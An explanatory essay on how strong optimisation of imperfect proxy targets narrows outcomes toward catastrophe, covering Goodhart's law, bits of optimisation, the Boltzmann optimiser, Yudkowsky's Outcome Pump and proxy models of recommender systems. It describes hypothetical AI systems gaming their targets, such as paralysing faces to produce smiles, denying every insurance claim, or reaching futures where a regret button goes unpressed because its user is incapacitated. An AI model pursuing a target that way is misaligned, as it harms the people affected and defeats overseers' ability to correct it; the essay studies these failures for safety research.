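# Optimisation strength and the narrowing of outcomes toward catastrophic states

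## Outcome space, targets and the strength of an optimiser

An optimiser is any process that makes states scoring higher on some target more likely than they would otherwise be. Natural selection is an optimiser whose target is reproduction, even though it has no mind. A chess program and a firm pursuing a sales target are also optimisers. The term suits writing on AI safety partly because it avoids the dispute over whether machines "really" think. The important questions for everyone else are which states of the world a process can bring about and how reliably it can do so.

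A strong optimiser makes the world end up in a small set of states, the ones that rank highest on its target. If the target is slightly wrong, that set may contain catastrophes. This may hold even when the target looks reasonable and weak pursuit of it does good. That is worrying because people observe weak pursuit before they decide whether to trust a system with more power.

### The terms, with a step counter

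Suppose an office worker wants a healthy year and buys a step counter. The *outcome space* is the set of all the ways her walking and health could go that year. The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if she never used the counter. The *true value* of an outcome is how good it is by her own standards, which here means how healthy she is. The *target* is what she tries to increase, her daily step count. This target is a *proxy* because steps only approximate health.

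Other writers use different terms for the same pair. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call them a true reward and a proxy reward in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use "human value function" and "agent value function".

Step count is a stock example of a proxy for health. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), lists it next to test scores for education, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. He also gives the usual statement of *Goodhart's law*, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before the office worker owned a counter, a doctor could learn something about her health from how much she walked, since people who feel well tend to walk more. Once she sets herself a target,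 the doctor learns less from her step count, because she takes some steps only to reach the target and may record a few others by clipping the counter to her dog.

That is the mild form of the law, in which the measure only loses information. In the harsher form, true value starts to fall as she pushes the proxy further. This is usually called *overoptimisation*, though Neth calls it proxy failure. The argument about catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, because a fall in health is still far from the worst year on the list.

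### Counting in bits

How strong is an optimiser? The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, an essay by a writer long associated with warnings about AI, and he expanded on it later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take the outcome that the optimiser reached. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high on its target, and work out what share of the outcome space they fill. If the space is finite and nothing favours one outcome over another, this is just counting. Otherwise the baseline distribution supplies the weights. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of the share:

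$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\text{baseline}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and an optimiser gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good as that result, which is a quarter of them, or 2 bits. The best outcome counts as 3 bits and the worst as 0. A result that only one random try in a million would match or beat counts as about 20 bits, and each further bit halves that share.

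The number can be read as a measure of how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how the optimiser works. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can't predict its moves, but can predict quite confidently that the game will end in one of the positions where Deep Blue has won. Yudkowsky warns that nobody can compute exact figures for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for cruder methods to approximate.

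### An optimiser with a dial

The bits measure is calculated from a result after the fact. To reason about what happens as an optimiser gets stronger, it helps to have an optimiser with adjustable strength. Cross and colleagues define a family of these. Each takes a baseline distribution $p$, a target $g$ and a strength $k$, and returns a new distribution over states. At $k = 0$ it must return the baseline unchanged. As $k$ rises, the average score on the target must never fall. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability of states scoring within any given distance of the maximum, however small, must approach 1.

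Their main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which borrows its form from statistical physics. The probability of state $x$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{k\,g(x)}$$

and dividing by the sum over all states makes the probabilities add up to one. The easiest way to see what this does is to compare two states. The odds of $x$ against $y$ are

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}\;e^{k\,(g(x)-g(y))}$$

so a state's lead on the target gets multiplied by $k$ and then goes into an exponent. For small $k$ the baseline still matters a great deal. For large $k$ the exponential swamps it, and a state that began as a freak possibility can take nearly everything, provided it scores highest. In the limit only the top-scoring states are left. (If several tie for first place, they share the probability in proportion to their baseline odds.)

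The step counter example illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose the office worker's year can go one of four ways, where $g$ is her daily steps in thousands and her health is scored from 0 to 10. In the ruinous year, she walks 20,000 steps a day through a stress fracture and wrecks her health.

| | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.25$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary year (4,000 steps, health 4) | 50% | 21.1% | 4.2% | under 0.1% |
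| Active year (8,000 steps, health 7) | 40% | 45.8% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| Hiking year (12,000 steps, health 9) | 9.9% | 30.8% | 45.6% | 3.2% |
| Ruinous year (20,000 steps, health 0) | 0.1% | 2.3% | 25.2% | 96.6% |
| Average daily steps | 6,400 | 8,700 | 12,700 | 19,700 |
| Average health | 5.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| KL divergence from baseline, in bits | 0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 9.5 |

Steps keep rising as $k$ increases. Health rises at first and then collapses, so anyone who tested the scheme only at $k = 0.25$ would have recommended it. At the baseline, the hiking year is 99 times as likely as the ruinous one. At $k = 1$, the ruinous year's lead of 8,000 steps multiplies its odds by $e^8$, or about 3,000, making it about 30 times as likely as the hiking year.

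The last row gives the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, because the value of $k$ depends on the units of the target. If we counted single steps instead of thousands, every $k$ in the table would be a thousand times smaller, though the outcomes would be the same. The KL divergence doesn't depend on those units, and it also lets us compare $k$ with Yudkowsky's count. The ruinous year has a baseline probability of one in a thousand, so it is worth about 10 bits by that count, and a distribution that puts all its weight on that year has a KL divergence of the same 10 bits. At $k = 1$ the KL divergence is most of the way to that value.

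### What the bits leave out

Readers found weaknesses in the bits measure from the start, though not all of them damage the argument about catastrophe.

The most common complaint about this measure is that it scores the result and ignores the search. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources aren't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. In the discussion of a later post, Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a commenter compared two puzzles. In the first, the solver has to find the number that must be added to a given $x$ to get a given $z$. In the second, the solver has to find true-or-false settings that give a logical formula a required value, a type of problem with no known fast general method. If a random guess is equally likely to succeed in both, a program that solves the first by subtraction scores exactly as many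 bits as one that solves the second.

Yudkowsky had already answered this complaint in the first essay by dividing the bits by the resources spent and reserving the word "intelligence" for that ratio. That is reasonable, but the complaint hardly matters to where the world ends up. The Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that resets time until its user's wish comes true, does no thinking but could still earn an enormous score, and its user would still have to live in the resulting world.

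A second complaint, from a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that the number mostly depends on the size of the problem space. For example, a program that picks the cheapest item from a list already sorted by price scores about 10 bits with a thousand items and about 20 with a million, though it only reads the first line in both cases. Comparing bits across different problems is therefore risky, but the narrowing argument compares them within one fixed outcome space, which is much safer.

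Armstrong raised a different worry, that the measure reflects how hard a result would be to hit by luck but doesn't measure how good the result is. He wrote that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reply in the comments counted this in the measure's favour, because in such a case the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction and the fault lies with the problem. That reply works for some purposes, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer danger from bits alone, since a large number of bits is compatible with a trivial change in anything people care about.

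The baseline is the most serious difficulty. The number of bits depends entirely on what would have happened without the optimiser, which nobody observes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that surveys the proposals, noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measure can capture that difference only if desert tacos are rare in its baseline, and the commenter argued that working out that baseline is the entire problem. Another objected that someone who knew exactly how a process worked would never be surprised by its results, so nothing would count as an optimiser to a perfect observer. The reply was that the baseline describes a world without the optimiser, so knowledge about the optimiser doesn't affect it. That is correct, but someone still has to describe that world, which is easy for a step counter in its box and much harder for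 natural selection. Any claim that a catastrophe lies "30 bits away" depends on such a description.

### Attempts at a better measure

Armstrong suggested measuring how far the world has moved from the status quo, using formulas he had proposed for AIs designed to have little impact. This measure doesn't use a target. It captures the size of an effect well, but it can't by itself distinguish steering from disruption, because an asteroid strike would score very high.

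*Towards Measures of Optimisation* keeps the target and makes the default distribution explicit, so 2 bits means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance by default. It also scores actions by averaging the bits over their possible outcomes. The post then tries to account for the size of an improvement. The intuition is that second place out of three should count for more when it is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. The proposed measure subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, then calculates what share of the expected utility under the default distribution comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

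The fix fails even without the flaw that the post reports. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to the total, so the top two make up all of it, and reaching second place scores zero bits however close it is to first. The reported flaw is that the score depends on the worst outcome anyone lists, even a made-up one with no chance of happening. According to the post, adding such an outcome can push the score as low as one likes. On the formula as described, the score would instead approach Yudkowsky's original count, which ignores the sizes of the improvements.

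The same post discusses a proposal by John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a probability distribution using an exponential much like the one in the Boltzmann optimiser. An extra bit of optimisation is then an extra unit of utility, so doubling the scale of the utility function doubles the measured optimisation. This is the same problem as with $k$, and it is a defect because decision theorists treat a utility function and a rescaled copy of it as the same preferences.

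MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid the scale problem by measuring how much better the hypothesis "this system is pursuing utility $U$" predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. Their model of a pursuer again has the exponential form, with a rationality parameter in place of $k$, but they set that parameter to whatever value predicts best. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting parameter and leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that goes towards the cheese four times out of five scores 0.19 (in natural-log units), and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum rises with more choices or more options, so the score still depends on problem size. The measure also captures whether behaviour looks aimed at a goal, which is slightly different from how much of the future a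 system controls.

None of these is clearly the right measure, but the argument about catastrophe probably needs only a ranking of optimisers by how far they shift probability towards outcomes that score higher on their targets. Every proposed measure that keeps a target can provide that ranking within a single problem.

### The argument as premises

1. Strong optimisation concentrates probability on the few states that score highest on the target.
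2. The target decides which states those are.
3. The target differs from true value.
4. The states that the target ranks highest may be catastrophic by the standard of true value.

Therefore, strong optimisation of a target may make catastrophe likely, even where weak optimisation of the same target did good.

The claim that optimisation concentrates probability is close to a definition, and Cross and colleagues include it in their definition of an optimiser. Whether a given AI system fits that definition remains open, and Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems are utility maximisers at all. The claim that the target determines where the probability goes is exact only in the limit of increasing optimisation strength. At moderate strength, the result also depends on the baseline probabilities, and a catastrophe that is rare enough at the start stays rare.

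These first two premises don't imply that the outcome will be bad. Yudkowsky's own illustration of a tiny region in a huge space is a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car. Its designers narrowed the possibilities enormously, and the result was a sensible family car. In the step counter example, the bad outcome comes from the health score of 0 assigned to the 20,000-step year. If we change that score to 10, as if her body could take it, every probability in the table stays the same, but average health at $k = 1$ rises to almost 10.

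*Optimization* opens with a line from Richard Dawkins to the effect that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. This is true, but a strong optimiser doesn't pick its final state at random. It seeks the states that rank highest on its target, and people chose or trained that target with at least some regard for what they value. The number of deadly arrangements shows that a target picked at random would very likely be terrible, but it doesn't show that a nearly right target would be.

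The argument therefore depends mainly on the last two premises. The easier one to accept is that the target differs from true value. Neth describes several ways this can happen. A proxy can leave out some of what people care about, include all of it with the wrong weights, or track something that is only correlated with it. Hardly anyone claims to have specified a target without any of these faults.

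But a proxy can differ from true value without causing disaster. Neth gives a case in which two goods compete for a fixed budget. True value counts the second good twice as much as the first, while the proxy counts only the second. The proxy is wrong to ignore the first good, but spending as much as possible on the second is the best plan by both standards, so unlimited optimisation of the proxy does no harm. At the other extreme are what Cross and colleagues call catastrophic targets, whose unlimited optimisation drives true value to its lowest possible level, as in the case of the step counter with the stress fracture.

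The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect real targets to resemble the second case more than the first, and especially to expect the states that score highest on a slightly wrong target to be worse than those that score fairly high. Competition for resources could be one reason, since past some point taking more steps leaves less time for sleep and recovery. Errors in the target could be another, because a strong optimiser tends to find high-scoring states, including those that score far higher than they should.

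## Wish-granting stories and the Outcome Pump

Folk tales about wishes, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for and it ruins him, already contain most of the argument. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought engineers should take these tales as warnings. He made this point briefly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) and at more length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

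### Wiener's literal-minded magic

In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the spell that stops it. The broom fetches water so efficiently that the boy nearly drowns. Wiener's industrial equivalent is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's military equivalent is a machine that learns nuclear strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points with a strategy that destroys the country.

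Wiener relied most on "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. An English family acquires a dried paw that grants three wishes, and the father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then tells the family that the son has died in the machinery, and offers them £200 as consolation. The parents wish their son back, but when something knocks at night, they use the last wish to make it go away. Wiener concluded that magic is dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded". The father never said that he didn't want the money if it meant losing his son, so the wish could be granted whether the son lived or died. Wiener expected machines that learn to be literal-minded in the same way. In the 1960 article, he wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful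 imitation of it".

Wiener also gave two reasons why bad purposes had done only limited damage so far. First, people usually get what they want by feedback, comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. They lose that chance with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, which is why he said he would hate to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over. Second, for most of history, people with a poor idea of what they wanted lacked the means to carry it out, so "human impotence", as he put it, shielded them from their folly. As in the step counter example, a bad target is fairly harmless at low optimisation strength, so nobody finds out how bad it is.

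Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as an example of a learning machine, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History quotes. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what someone put into it. Its apparent intentions, he said, are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or derived from these by rules the programmer also specified.

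Samuel's answer is a good one to stories about a hostile genie. Wiener had told that kind of story himself in 1949, when he warned, in words that Vice reprints, that the genie would not go back into the bottle willingly and that people had no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them. By the 1960s he worried mainly about literal-mindedness, and Samuel's answer doesn't help much with that. The father himself intended to get the £200 and specified it in advance. His son's death was among the intermediate steps, which is where Samuel's derived intentions belong.

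### Later genies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for this failure, in which an AI satisfies the stated criterion of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. Suppose the goal is to make people smile. A weak system might tell jokes, while a very powerful one could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that the AI may do this even with an accurate model of what the programmers meant.

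In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan retell the stories of Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold, and Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered. Their modern example is an insurance company's AI agent, which clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. They argue that the main changes since Midas are how fast a wish comes true and how few people have to agree to it first.

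In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, which they name after the god who granted Midas his wish, delivers something that fits the description but isn't what the user wanted, such as a coffee plantation instead of a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie delivers what the user wanted but harms others in the process, for example by posing as millions of buyers to get a concert ticket and crowding out everyone else. In the terms used so far, the target in a Dionysus failure ranks the wrong states highest even on the matter the user asked about, while the target in a golem failure is fine on that matter but omits everything else. Schneier and Raghavan note that one botched task can show both faults.

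Schneier and Raghavan think Midas couldn't have listed in advance all the restrictions his wish needed. A commenter on their essay disagreed, suggesting that he could have wished to turn only rocks into gold. That restriction would work well, partly because Midas's power is weak. He can change only what he touches, one object at a time, and he can see what he is about to touch.

### What the argument takes from the stories

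| In the stories | In the argument |
|---|---|
| The power that grants the wish | An optimiser much stronger than its user |
| The wording of the wish | The target |
| What the wisher took for granted | The part of true value that the target omits |
| The way the wish comes true | Whichever high-scoring state the optimiser reaches |
| The wisher finding out at the end | Feedback that comes too late to correct anything |

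(The computer scientist Stuart Russell later restated the part about omissions in terms of variables that a target leaves out.)

The table leaves out much of what makes the tales entertaining, most obviously malice. The plot of "The Monkey's Paw" works without it, although a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay on wishes called the paw actively malevolent, and Jacobs gives some support for this, since a holy man made the paw to prove the folly of defying fate. A working family has few ways of getting £200 by tomorrow, and compensation for a death at the factory may be among the likelier ones. A mindless process that kept only the futures in which the family gets £200 could therefore lead to the same death.

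The problem doesn't depend on word games either. Schneier and Raghavan repeat an old joke from a book on AI by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A storyteller can always find a loophole like that in a sentence. But an optimiser's target may be a sensor reading, which has no wording to misread and can still leave out the son.

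The argument applies even when a wish can be followed by another or reversed. The monkey's paw grants three wishes, and the family uses the second to try to repair the damage from the first, but the attempt goes horribly wrong. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a spell can stop the broom. The argument requires only that the correction comes too late, or that preventing it is one of the ways to score well.

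### How the pump works

Yudkowsky (2007) removed all of these extras at once in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The essay begins by sorting genies into three kinds: those that are safe because you can ask them to do whatever you *should* wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. It then illustrates the second kind with a device that has no mind.

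The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its sensors are connected to a coin and it is set to accept only heads, a user who flips the coin will see heads. The user can also assign each outcome a probability of reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds change from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails, because tails is 99 times as likely to occur without a reset.

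The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let $p(x)$ be the baseline probability of a future $x$, and $r(x)$ its reset probability. On each run, the world lands on $x$ and keeps it with probability $p(x)(1-r(x))$. Otherwise time starts again from the same point. The future that finally sticks is therefore $x$ with probability

$$\frac{p(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y p(y)\,(1-r(y))}$$

where the sum runs over all possible futures. If the pump accepts every future with some property and rejects all others, the formula is ordinary conditional probability: the baseline distribution, given that the wish came true. If $1-r(x)$ grows exponentially with a score, it is the Boltzmann optimiser again. Yudkowsky's example for this graded kind of wish is a machine that spits out money. A $10 result might have a reset probability of 99.999999%, and a $100 result one of 99.99999%. Both numbers look like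 certainty, but the $100 result escapes ten times as often, and this is enough to push the payout upwards without anyone knowing the maximum.

The pump can't break the laws of physics. If the user enters an outcome that is too unlikely, the time machine fails mechanically before that outcome occurs. Yudkowsky mentions this in passing, but it matters a great deal to the pump's safety.

### The burning building

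In Yudkowsky's story, the user of the pump is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and her elderly mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photograph of her mother, has the pump identify the rest of her mother's body, and sets the reset probability to fall as her mother gets further from the centre of the building.

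The gas main explodes and throws her mother's body high into the air, so its distance from the centre of the building increases quickly.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, so the pump should avoid results that upset her enough to press it. A burning beam falls on her just as she starts to reach for the button. The setting penalises pressing the button, so a future can avoid the penalty either because she is content or because she died before she could press it.

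Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how much of a request is unspoken because they don't consider plans they would rate as horrible. A neighbour who heard "get my mother out of the building" might help or might walk away, but wouldn't think of blowing up the building. As evidence, he cites some early biologists who expected that natural selection acting on whole groups would favour animals that held back from breeding when numbers had to stay low. When experimenters later selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves. This is the best evidence in the essay because it comes from an actual experiment.

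### Patches and rising power

The natural response is to forbid explosions, so the user adds a near-certain reset for any future in which the building materials spread over too large a volume. In the future that results, her mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Yudkowsky parodies the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes that even a malicious genie couldn't twist. His parody wish adds clauses that rule out exploding the building, crumbling the walls until the building has no boundary, and waiting for a rescue worker to carry out the body after the fire. He compares this to programming arithmetic by entering every sum separately. The user forbids each route on which she foresees her mother dying, so she is writing down her own judgement of every possible path through time, one by one.

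She could instead list what she cares about, beginning with her mother being alive. But she also cares about injuries and trauma. She would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog if the rescue required it, but probably not the death of a neighbour. The choice is harder if a convicted murderer would die trying to save her mother, or if her mother has only eighteen months to live anyway. Each of these considerations matters only for some ways of getting her mother to safety.

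The outcome of the first wish also gets worse as the pump gets stronger. An explosion kills the mother while increasing her distance from the building. A nuclear weapon increases the distance more, and a still more powerful pump could throw her body out of the Solar System. Beyond that, Yudkowsky expects something that no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon. The extra power adds distance, which nobody wants for its own sake, and spreads the damage to the neighbours and then to the city.

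Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The route a genie takes to grant a wish determines which of your values matter, and you can't foresee that route, so any value you leave out may be the one you needed. Only a genie that shares all your criteria is safe, and you can just switch such a genie on without wishing for anything.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stresses that the essay is about how much information a system's goals must contain. He treats whether a machine that understands the wish would also act on it as a separate question. He guesses that the goals must contain between a hundred and a billion bits. These bits measure the length of a description of a good enough target, and are unrelated to the bits of optimisation that measure how improbable an outcome is.

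The argument shows that no short wish is guaranteed to turn out well, because any omitted value may prove decisive, but it doesn't show that a short wish will probably end badly. That depends on how likely the various routes are, and the essay gives no probabilities.

### The fire with numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. The pump checks the mother's position two minutes after the wish. Without the pump, she would have a 10% chance of being alive 30 metres away after an ordinary rescue, a 5% chance of being dead at the same distance because someone carried her body out, and a 0.001% chance of being killed by an explosion that throws her more than 100 metres. Otherwise she would still be inside. The user can accept any future in which her mother is more than 20 metres away, or insist on more than 100.

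| | No wish | "Beyond 20 metres" | "Beyond 100 metres" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still inside | 84.999% | 0 | 0 |
| Alive at 30 metres | 10% | 66.7% | 0 |
| Dead at 30 metres | 5% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Thrown past 100 metres | 0.001% | under 0.01% | almost 100% |
| Bits of optimisation | 0 | 2.7 | 16.6 |

The 20-metre wish is a crude proxy that leaves out her life, her health and the dog. Yet it raises her chance of survival from one in ten to two in three, because most ordinary ways of leaving a burning building are rescues. The 100-metre wish almost certainly kills her, even though it uses the same scanner and the same kind of target.

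A simple bound explains the difference. When the pump accepts a set of futures and rejects the rest, it divides the baseline probability of each accepted future by the probability of the whole set. A wish that costs $b$ bits can therefore make no future more than $2^b$ times as likely as before. At 2.7 bits this factor is about 6.7, so an explosion that began at one in 100,000 stays a freak event. At 16.6 bits the factor is 100,000. (Quantilisers, agents that pick at random from the top share of a baseline distribution, rely on the same bound.)

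The distance itself doesn't make the second wish dangerous. If the pump checked after twenty minutes instead of two, an ambulance might by then have driven her past 100 metres alive in 8% of baseline futures and dead in 3%. "Beyond 100 metres" would then take about 3.2 bits of optimisation, and she would survive 73% of the time.

Yudkowsky's user instead set the pump so that further was always better, with no cut-off. Suppose a future's chance of escaping a reset is proportional to $e^{kd}$, where $d$ is her mother's distance in metres, and the explosion throws her mother 120 metres. Her mother's chance of survival rises from 10% at $k=0$ to a peak of about 42% near $k=0.085$, then falls to 1% at $k=0.15$. The cut-off does better than this graded wish at every value of $k$, and it is also easier to use. With the graded wish, the user must choose $k$, and the value at which rescue gives way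 to explosion depends on how improbable the explosion was, which she cannot know.

### Are mild wishes safe?

Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's essay on these grounds. One commenter called it wrong because people leave burning buildings alive far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out. On this view, only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. The commenter compared two settings. The extreme one required the mother to be more than 100 metres away within five seconds. The mild one allowed twenty minutes and reset 99.9% of the futures that failed. The mild setting would probably save her, unless her survival was very unlikely to begin with.

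Another reader was more optimistic about patches, arguing that because the pump favours probable futures, adding enough clauses must at some point make the right solutions more likely than the wrong ones. The reader asked how likely a nuclear explosion was compared with the fire brigade turning up.

The invented numbers partly support this. Adding "alive" to the 20-metre wish rules out the futures in which someone carries out a body. It raises the optimisation required only from 2.7 bits to 3.3, and makes an ordinary rescue nearly certain. Adding "alive" to the 100-metre wish raises the requirement to 26.6 bits, if one person in a thousand survives such a blast, and the mother lands 120 metres away, alive but presumably badly injured. A patch helps when the wish still accepts good ordinary futures; otherwise, it can only make the pump select a stranger accident.

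The regret button behaves the same way. Suppose the user would press it whenever her mother dies, unless something incapacitates the user first. She is incapacitated in one ordinary failed rescue in a thousand, and in one explosion in ten. With the button, the 20-metre wish gives a live rescue more than 99.9% of the time. With the 100-metre wish, every accepted future contains the explosion, so the button only selects for the one explosion in ten that also incapacitates the user. This takes another 3.3 bits of optimisation and turns a one-in-ten risk to her into a near certainty. A safety device that works well in every mild test can therefore cause further harm under strong optimisation.

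One defender of the essay argued that it was about a genie trying to subvert the wish, the kind of genie the Open-Source Wish Project had assumed. The defender withdrew this claim after rereading the description of the pump, which has no aims and only repeats the same stretch of time.

The better reply was to ask which probabilities the pump samples. They can't be the user's expectations, since a gas explosion had never crossed her mind. They must come from physics, and the commenters disagreed about which futures physics would make most likely. One thought they would be those that moved matter the least, perhaps a small local rise in temperature that set off a chain reaction in the gas. By that reasoning, getting the fire brigade there five minutes early would require much larger changes. An opponent answered that tiny disturbances have their largest effects in sensitive systems, so the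 pump would be more likely to corrupt its own scanner, or to make a firefighter set out earlier by nudging their brain. The first commenter doubted that brains were so easy to nudge.

Nobody settled this, and nobody could, because the machine is imaginary. The opponent's useful conclusion was that if the pump samples from a bizarre distribution, bizarre results come from the pump and tell us little about the wish. The reply was that physics is itself a bizarre, inhuman distribution, and so are many others that a powerful machine might draw on.

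The reader who had called mild wishes safe also conceded that the world may be close to deterministic over five minutes, and that if the mother was almost certain to die, even a modest-sounding wish selects a freak event. In the example, this would be the case if the same fire happened on a night when the nearest fire engine was an hour away, the chance of a live rescue was 0.0002%, the chance of someone carrying out her body was 0.0001%, and the explosion was as likely as before. "Beyond 20 metres" would then take 16.2 bits instead of 2.7, and would produce the explosion 77% of the time and a live rescue 15% of the time. The user would have entered the same wish on the same machine, and could not see from the display that it was dangerous that night.

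The objection therefore seems right that "no wish is safe" is too strong a claim about a device that conditions on a baseline. The explosion in the essay depends on either a graded wish at a high setting or a baseline in which rescue was nearly hopeless. Still, a wish is about as safe as it is probable, and the wisher can't tell from its wording how probable it is.

### Limits on the pump

If improbability is the danger, one could limit how improbable a future the pump can reach. A commenter proposed replacing the scanners with a keypad. The resets end when the user types a password to show she is satisfied, but a random source also ends them occasionally, regardless of what has happened.

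Suppose the random source stops the pump in one run out of a thousand. The 20-metre wish still succeeds 99% of the time, because an accepted future usually turns up long before a random stop. But the 100-metre wish almost always fails, because the explosion occurs once in 100,000 runs and the random stop a hundred times as often. About 99% of the time, the user gets an ordinary evening, with her mother's original chance of rescue.

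Yudkowsky's pump already has something like this, since it tends to break down when the wish is too unlikely. Whether the mother dies in an explosion depends on how reliable the manufacturer made the pump, so better engineering removes this protection. A scanner fault has a similar effect. If the scanner wrongly places her past 100 metres once in 10,000 runs, the demanding wish ends in a misreading ten times out of eleven. The pump then registers success, but the mother is wherever she would have been anyway.

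The proposal lists two weaknesses in the password. The user might have a strange kind of stroke that makes her type it, or someone might point a gun at her and demand it. An earlier version of the idea described a third possibility, in which a spontaneous change to her brain makes her hate her mother. All of these are much less likely than an ordinary rescue, so the keypad would work very well for most fires, but it fails when the future she wants is less likely than a stroke that makes her type the password.

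Another reader doubted that anyone would face such a machine unprepared, because engineers refine a technology through use and a device that kept destroying its customers' surroundings wouldn't find buyers. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently powerful pump could bring about still more powerful pumps. Trial and error teaches the user how to handle a genie weaker than she is, but those lessons may not apply to the stronger ones. The protection that Wiener attributed to impotence can therefore disappear between one wish and the next.

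Finally, a commenter questioned Yudkowsky's assumption that a genie with all your criteria would do no harm. The commenter pointed out that people have only ever applied their criteria to the limited choices within reach. Tastiness was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers learned to search a much larger space of foods for the tasty ones. If a genie searched a still larger space for whatever people judge best, its results might lack other good properties that used to come along with the things people chose. Another reader asked how those properties could be valuable if human judgement didn't value them, at least unconsciously, and the commenter admitted that the worry might be confused. But if human judgement only approximates what is worth having, then even a wish that spelled out an entire morality would still be a proxy for it.

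## A fixed budget spent on only some of what people value

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables while its objective depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas.

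The remark doesn't explain why optimisation would change the other variables. A heating system's target leaves out the colour of the curtains, but the system doesn't change it. Leaving something out of a target is dangerous only if the optimiser gains by changing it, as it can when the things people value compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this competition.

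### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature people care about. True value and cost both rise with every feature, and a state is feasible only if its total cost stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy rises with each feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the optimiser moves through feasible states in such a way that its proxy score approaches the highest score available. Unlike the Boltzmann optimiser, theirs involves no probabilities, so optimisation strength here means how close the proxy score is to its maximum.

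Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content on a website. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four quantities. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. When they ran the example, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

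As an example with invented starting values, suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and quality, and the optimiser raises these two equally while lowering the other two equally.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
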